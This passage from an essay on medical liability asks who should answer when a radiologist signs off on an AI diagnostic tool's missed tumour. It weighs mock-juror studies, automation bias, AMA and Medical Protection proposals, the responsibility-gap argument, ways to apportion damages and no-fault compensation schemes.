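American participants rated the same treatment about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whether or not the treatment was standard. German doctors rated non-standard treatment 0.8 points higher when the AI had supported it, but the difference for standard treatment could be due to chance. Among other Germans, the AI's support made a clear difference only for standard treatment. Court-appointed experts may therefore be at least as impressed as jurors by a doctor's agreement with AI.

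The differences are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale. Participants judged accepting and rejecting non-standard advice about equally, so a doctor who refuses an unusual recommendation may not be taking much legal risk. But the test counted gaps of up to half a standard deviation as equal, so there could still be a small preference for following the AI. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded many of the people they recruited, including more than a third of the doctors, under rules set in advance about incomplete answers and failed attention checks.

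### The incentive to defer

Suppose software flags 100 scans that a radiologist believes are normal, and she is right about 97. If she dismisses every flag, three patients go untreated, and the *NEJM AI* results suggest that each would have a stronger case against her than if the hospital had never bought the software. If she orders more tests for all 100, she is much less likely to be sued, but 97 people get unnecessary tests. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine because it raises costs and makes patients anxious.

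Ordering the tests may be the right decision when they are cheap and a missed bleed can kill. It is harder to defend when the next step is surgery or a biopsy. Fear of a lawsuit gives her a reason to follow the flag whether or not she thinks it is correct. Judges who follow a risk score to protect themselves and doctors who follow NarxCare are in a similar position. Experienced readers are good at dismissing false alarms, and this incentive discourages them from using that skill.

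Fear of being sued gives a radiologist less reason to search scans on which the software has marked nothing. If she misses a problem that the software also missed, mock jurors judge her about as they would have without AI. Yet the tool's misses hurt the performance of Chen's mammogram readers far more than its false alarms did. A radiologist who responded only to the risk of being sued would therefore check most carefully the areas the software had already marked.

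Reading each scan twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after, might reduce a radiologist's legal risk, and it is one of the better-supported ways to limit automation bias. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that it would also take longer. But it may not help a patient whose bleed the AI correctly flags. Fogliato's veterinary radiologists almost never changed an answer once they had recorded it, even when the AI disagreed. A radiologist who has already recorded "no bleed" could be more likely to dismiss the flag, and could then defend that mistake more easily in court. Participants in the *Nature Health* study were told only that the radiologist had read the scan first, so a hurried first reading might protect her as well as a careful one.

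### From mock jurors to real claims

Participants in these studies read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses for both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with one another. A radiologist's lawyer could call an expert to explain that the bleed was faint or that the software had raised many false alarms that day. The participants also knew that the patient had been badly hurt and, in the cases where the AI had flagged the problem, that the AI had been right. Hindsight affects real jurors too, but they would have more evidence to weigh against it.

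Discussion could also make the effect larger, because the side with a majority on the first vote often prevails. If each of twelve jurors independently had a 50% chance of siding with the patient, she would have a majority on the first vote about 39% of the time. If each had a 72.9% chance, she would have one about 92% of the time. A 23-point gap between individuals could therefore become a much wider gap between verdicts. This calculation probably exaggerates the difference, however, because real jurors share the same evidence and their votes would not be independent.

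Most malpractice claims settle before trial, according to Penn State Health News. Jurors' opinions still matter, because lawyers and insurers settle partly on what they expect a jury to do. But nobody has shown that settlements are larger when an AI system had flagged the problem, or that radiologists dismiss fewer flags because they fear being sued. Insurers could study the first question once enough claim records include what the software found. Hospitals could study the second by comparing how often their radiologists dismiss false alarms in an anonymous test with how often they do so in their daily work.

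## Who should answer for an approved error

Responsibility for an approved error could fall on the reviewer, on the organisations that built and deployed the system, on several parties in shares, or on nobody. Whom courts and mock jurors blame now doesn't settle whom they should blame. Each answer seems right for some examples, so it helps to test them all on the same one.

In the earlier example, a hospital radiologist with forty seconds for each mammogram signs a normal report after the software leaves a visible tumour unmarked. The cancer goes untreated for a year. Suppose the developer knew from its own tests that the software often missed such tumours, but gave the hospital only an average score. The hospital requires its radiologists to use the software and has never tested how many of the software's misses they catch. The radiologist had told her manager that the pace was too fast,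 and had kept signing reports.

### The radiologist who signed

The radiologist chose her profession and, in return for a licence, a salary and the public's trust, accepted a duty to the women whose mammograms she reads. The tumour was visible, and she was the last person who could have stopped the error. The woman's doctor relied on her signature as evidence that a qualified person had looked. If nobody holds her to that, her approval is worth little to the patient. A speaker on an AMA panel told doctors who use AI that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. The same speaker wanted the law to make developers disclose what their tools can and can't do.

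Holding the expert responsible might also make her check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), in which people worked with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to have to justify their accuracy or their overall performance to someone else showed less automation bias than those who didn't have to answer for anything. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already tested accountability on two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

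Experts may not respond to accountability in the same way. In the cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by searching the data afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. People with a licence at stake may also already feel about as accountable as they can. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, notes that little research covers accountability when people work with automation. No experiment seems to have shown that radiologists catch more AI errors because they expect to answer for them.

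Participants in the 2000 experiment expected to explain themselves, but nobody threatened them with a lawsuit. The experiment therefore gives more support to making the radiologist explain her readings than to making her pay damages for errors in them. It gives no reason to think that holding her accountable for her speed, as a forty-second limit does, would make her check better.

The main objection to holding the reviewer responsible is that she would take the blame for things she didn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the system.

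A death in Arizona shows both the strength and the limits of this idea. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators faulted both her and Uber, which they said had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She took much of the blame for a system that Uber designed, although she could have put down her phone.

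The radiologist had less control than Vasquez. She was looking at the image, but the software flagged nothing, which probably made her less likely to report the tumour. At the rates in Yan Chen's mammogram study, she would miss 29 in 100 such tumours without the software and 61 with it. She would have found about 32 of those 61, or a little over half, on her own. The rates are only a rough guide because Chen's readers had no forty-second limit, but they suggest close to even odds that the woman's cancer went unnoticed because the hospital had bought the software.

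She did control whether to sign. She had told her manager that she was approving scans she hadn't had time to read properly, yet each time she signed, she was telling a doctor that she had. That is a fault, but a narrower one than missing the tumour. How serious it is depends on what would have happened if she had refused. If she could have slowed down and explained the backlog, she deserves a good share of the blame. If the hospital would have replaced her with someone who kept to the pace, she would have lost her job and the patients would have been no safer. A profession can sometimes ask its members to make that sacrifice, but a hospital can't rely on it to keep patients safe.

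### The organisations that control the pace and the error rate

Responsibility could instead fall on the organisations with the most control. The hospital chose the software, required its use and set the pace of work. Giving each of 50,000 mammograms two minutes instead of forty seconds would take about 1,100 more hours of radiologists' time a year, which a manager can pay for but a radiologist can't. The developer could have told the hospital about the weakness, or fixed it once for every hospital. Making these organisations pay for errors would give the people who can change the most a reason to act.

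The AMA has spent the autumn of 2026 arguing for something close to this. An October issue brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA thinks it wrong to rely on doctors to keep AI tools from harming patients, because doctors don't control much of how companies build the tools or how hospitals use them.

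In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended, Bettelheim reports. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors that result from making physicians use a particular product. The policy, which the House of Delegates adopted on 9 November, also seeks protection for physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

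In the tumour case, the AMA's rules would make the hospital liable because it required the software. The developer would share liability if a court found the software defective. The radiologist would not be liable if she had used it "as intended", and many cases would depend on what that phrase means. If the instructions require radiologists to read the whole image independently, a forty-second glance isn't the intended use. A developer could write the instructions so strictly that almost every missed tumour counted as misuse. The law would then need to hold hospitals liable for misuse when they make proper use impossible.

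Medical Protection, a British mutual organisation that supports doctors facing claims, warns in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) that a clinician who follows bad AI advice could become a "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim about a system she hardly controls. A clinician who rejects good advice could also face a claim. The paper asks the government to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability, which means the maker must pay for harm from a defect even if it took care. Britain's present law on defective products dates from 1987 and mainly covers physical goods.

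One of Medical Protection's two invented examples closely resembles the tumour case. Software finds nothing on the chest X-ray of a 64-year-old man with a cough. Reassured, a radiologist reports nothing significant, and six months later doctors find lung cancer that has spread to his bones. Medical Protection thinks both the radiologist and the developer should be liable, whereas the AMA's rules might remove the doctor's share. It doesn't discuss the hospital's share, although the hospital may have done the most to cause the miss in the tumour case.

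Medical Protection also describes a 2025 white paper, produced with its own foundation, which recommended that AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations until the law changes. That might help a family doctor who receives a suggested dose, but it would do little for the radiologist, because a missing mark misled her.

Both organisations represent doctors. The AMA lobbies for them, and Medical Protection helps its members with negligence claims, so it gains when developers bear more of the cost. Hospitals and device makers have interests too. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, while AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the American regulator to avoid monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance*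 (2026) reports that the Medical Protection Society told an Irish consultation that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility for how their systems perform.

Doctors have an interest in the AMA's proposals, which doesn't make the proposals wrong but is a reason to look hard at what they leave out. They do less to address whether a reviewer protected from liability would still check the software's work. If a radiologist is protected whether she follows the software or rejects it, she no longer has a legal reason to defer to it, which is an improvement. But she also has one less reason to search the parts of the image it left unmarked. A computer aid can have a similar effect even without a change in the law, because it can weaken its user's sense that she is responsible for the decision, as Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface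 Design*.

Nobody has measured how much fear of a lawsuit contributes to careful reading. Skitka's results suggest that removing accountability could do harm, while the pilots' results suggest that professionals may not need much outside pressure. Legislators could reduce the risk by making the protection conditional. For example, a radiologist might qualify only if she had recorded her own reading before she saw the software's, at a pace the hospital had tested. Her professional regulator could still act against her if she signed without looking. A similar arrangement already exists for hospital doctors in England, where the NHS trust normally pays the claim and the General Medical Council can discipline the doctor.

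### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she could foresee its behaviour and had enough control to change it.
2. A learning machine gets its behaviour from data and experience. Nobody writes the rule behind a particular output, so its maker can't predict that output.
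3. The person who operates the machine understands it no better and can't correct the rule either.
4. Nobody else is in a better position to foresee or control the output.
5. So when the output does harm, nobody is responsible for it.

Matthias didn't think society could realistically give these machines up, so he expected that it would have to face the responsibility gap. His argument has some appeal in the case of the tumour. No engineer decided that the software should miss this woman's cancer, nobody at the developer could have explained in advance why it would, and the radiologist couldn't have known that it was about to.

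But although the developer couldn't name the woman, it knew that the software would miss some tumours like hers. Similarly, a drug company whose medicine harms one patient in a thousand is still expected to warn doctors, even though it can't say which patient will be harmed. The claim that a maker must be able to predict the particular output is therefore too strong, at least for software tested on thousands of cases.

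Expert review also weakens the claim that the operator has no control. The radiologist couldn't change the software's rule, but she could check its output against the image and stop it from reaching the patient. The claim is much stronger where output takes effect without review, or where the reviewer has nothing to check it against. A review that is only a formality recreates the gap in responsibility, because the hospital can name someone who had formal control but none in practice.

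The gap would be harder to dismiss if the developer had tested honestly and disclosed everything, the hospital had allowed plenty of time, and the tumour had been so faint that most specialists would have missed it. Nobody would then have done anything wrong. This also happens in medicine without AI, and people usually call it bad luck. A defender of Matthias can answer that something is still missing, because a radiologist who overlooks a faint tumour can tell the patient what she saw and why it looked harmless. The software can't do this, and its makers may not know why it made the error. The gap in this case is mostly a lack of explanation.

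In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that people can control a system without directing its every action, as long as it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing means that its actions lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

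Under tracing, a driver who was too drunk to avoid a pedestrian is still to blame, because he chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, nobody could have made the software mark the tumour when it read the scan, but people made earlier choices that led to the miss.

The hospital's arrangement fails both conditions. The number of scans waiting set the pace, which didn't slow when a woman's difficult scan needed more attention. Also, no single person understood enough to answer for the result. The developer knew the software's weakness, the radiologist knew that she was rushed, and the manager, who could have acted on both facts, knew only that the radiologist was rushed.

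Critics can object that this describes a well-run system but doesn't say whom to blame when one is run badly. If nobody met the tracing condition, perhaps Matthias was right about this case. The best answer is that somebody caused the gap. The manager could have asked for error rates by type of tumour or tested the software on a few hundred old mammograms before requiring it, and the developer could have volunteered what it knew. How much blame they deserve depends on what a reasonable hospital would have asked, which neither hospitals nor regulators have settled. Tracing blame to earlier choices works only when people already have some idea of which choices they are supposed to make carefully.

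### Dividing the bill by who could have prevented the error

If several people could have prevented the error, each could answer for a share. Under the AMA's governance framework for clinical AI, released on 13 October, healthcare providers should decide who is accountable by asking how much authority and control each party had, what it knew about the risks and whether it could have prevented the harm, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The framework is voluntary, as KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) notes. Older AMA policy, reprinted in the American Medical Association's *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), similarly holds that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm.

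The principle is hard to turn into percentages. Suppose the hospital finally ran tests on old mammograms with tumours of this kind and got the following hypothetical results.

| How the radiologist worked | Tumours missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Software marks nothing, forty seconds** | 60 |
| **Software marks nothing, two minutes** | 45 |
| **Two minutes, and she decides before seeing the software's answer** | 30 |
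| **Software marks the tumour, forty seconds** | 10 |

The hospital could have prevented 30 of the 60 misses by changing the pace and the order of reading. The developer could have prevented 50 of them if its software had marked the tumours. These add up to more than 60 because either party could have prevented many of the same misses. A court could divide the damages between them 30 to 50, but the figures don't require that split, and it would leave out the radiologist.

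It also leaves out the cost of avoiding the error. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should tend to fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The developer might have been able to mark these tumours only by making the software more sensitive, which would have meant recalling thousands of healthy women. The hospital could have halved the misses with about 1,100 hours of radiologists' time and a change to what appears on the screen first. If so, the hospital should bear more of the cost than it would on the raw numbers alone. But the developer could have sent its test results to the hospital for almost nothing, which is a strong reason to make it pay heavily for withholding them.

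For any of this to work, a court would need records showing which version of the software read the mammogram, what it displayed, and when the radiologist opened the image and signed. It would also need the software's error rate for that kind of tumour and the hospital's own results for its reviewers. The AMA's older policy would help with some of this, since it calls for AI use to go into the medical record and for developers to disclose their validation evidence and known limitations. It would also make anyone who bars customers by contract from discussing a product's flaws liable for any resulting harm. Since June 2025, makers of AI medical devices in Great Britain have had to monitor their products in use, investigate serious problems and inform customers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026).

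The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short here. The woman's cancer went untreated for a year, so a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the relevant one before anyone knew it mattered. Screening logs should last at least until the next round and for some time after it.

Sharing liability may also leave the patient facing three defendants who blame one another. The EU's new product liability rules already prevent the developer from paying her less because others are also at fault, and legislators could apply the same principle to the hospital. The patient would then collect the whole sum from whichever party she sued, and the organisations could argue over their shares at their own expense.

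### Compensation without proof of fault

New Zealand avoids most of the argument over who should answer for a medical injury. In 1974 it replaced most lawsuits over personal injury with a public scheme. Since 2005, a patient injured by treatment, or by a failure to treat in time, has been able to claim without showing that anyone made a mistake. In exchange, she generally can't sue for compensation. She still has to show that the care caused an injury, not merely that the treatment didn't work.

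Such a scheme suits the hardest case for every other answer, in which the tumour was faint and everybody behaved well. It would also suit a woman whose hospital had lost its logs. She would need her two mammograms and a specialist to say that the tumour was visible on the first, but she wouldn't have to reconstruct what the software displayed.

A fund that covered only AI errors would be harder to defend. If two women had the same kind of tumour missed, one by a radiologist using AI and one by a radiologist working without it, only the first could claim. The fund would also have to decide whether the AI had made a difference in her case, which is the dispute it was meant to avoid. New Zealand doesn't have this problem because its scheme covers treatment injuries of every kind.

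Critics say that paying compensation without proof of fault removes the pressure to improve, but varying the size of contributions can restore some of it. The United States pays for vaccine injuries from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against. A similar charge on mammograms could vary with error rates. If ten women a year won £100,000 each, the average charge across 50,000 mammograms would be £20. A hospital whose software and radiologists together missed tumours at half the average rate might pay £10. This works only if an independent body publishes error rates for the software and radiologists combined. Charging for the software's errors alone would reward a hospital for buying better software even if it kept rushing its radiologists.

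### Separating compensation, blame and explanation

Much of the dispute comes from expecting one person to meet three different claims. The woman needs money for treatment and lost earnings, she is owed an account of what happened, and people who behaved badly should face some consequence. *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a book from the US National Academies, divides accountability into the questions of who must answer to whom, for what, by which rules and with what consequences. The answers can differ for each of the woman's claims.

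| | Compensation | Explanation | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | Pays her in full, then recovers a share | Why it allowed forty seconds and never tested its reviewers | For ignoring a warning about the pace |
| **Developer** | Reimburses the hospital for a defect | What its tests found about such tumours | For disclosing only the average |
| **Radiologist** | Pays nothing herself | What she looked at, and when | For signing reports she thought she had rushed |

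This division fits the facts as given. Different facts would change who is to blame, but not much else. If the radiologist had signed without opening the image, most of the blame for that reading would be hers. If the hospital had allowed two minutes and the developer had disclosed its results, there might be nobody to blame, but the woman would still need the money and the explanation.

Separating the claims may also produce better explanations. A radiologist who could lose a lawsuit has good reason to say little about how long she looked at a scan. She could be more open if the hospital paid regardless and nobody could use her account to prove negligence. The hospital and other radiologists could then learn from it. The same division works outside medicine. An agency that wrongly refused a benefit can backdate the payment, and the caseworker who signed may deserve no blame, but the claimant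 should still hear why the software recommended refusal and why nobody noticed the error.

When someone was reckless, a payment and an account of what happened are not enough. Reckless people should still lose their jobs or licences, and sometimes be prosecuted. But those penalties fall unevenly. The radiologist has a licence to lose, while the manager who set the reading pace and the engineer who left a result out of the sales material may have none. Even if she were taken out of the lawsuit, she would be the easiest person to punish. A hospital could make this fairer by having the manager sign for the reading pace and attach the test results that justify it, so that someone besides the radiologist is on record as responsible.
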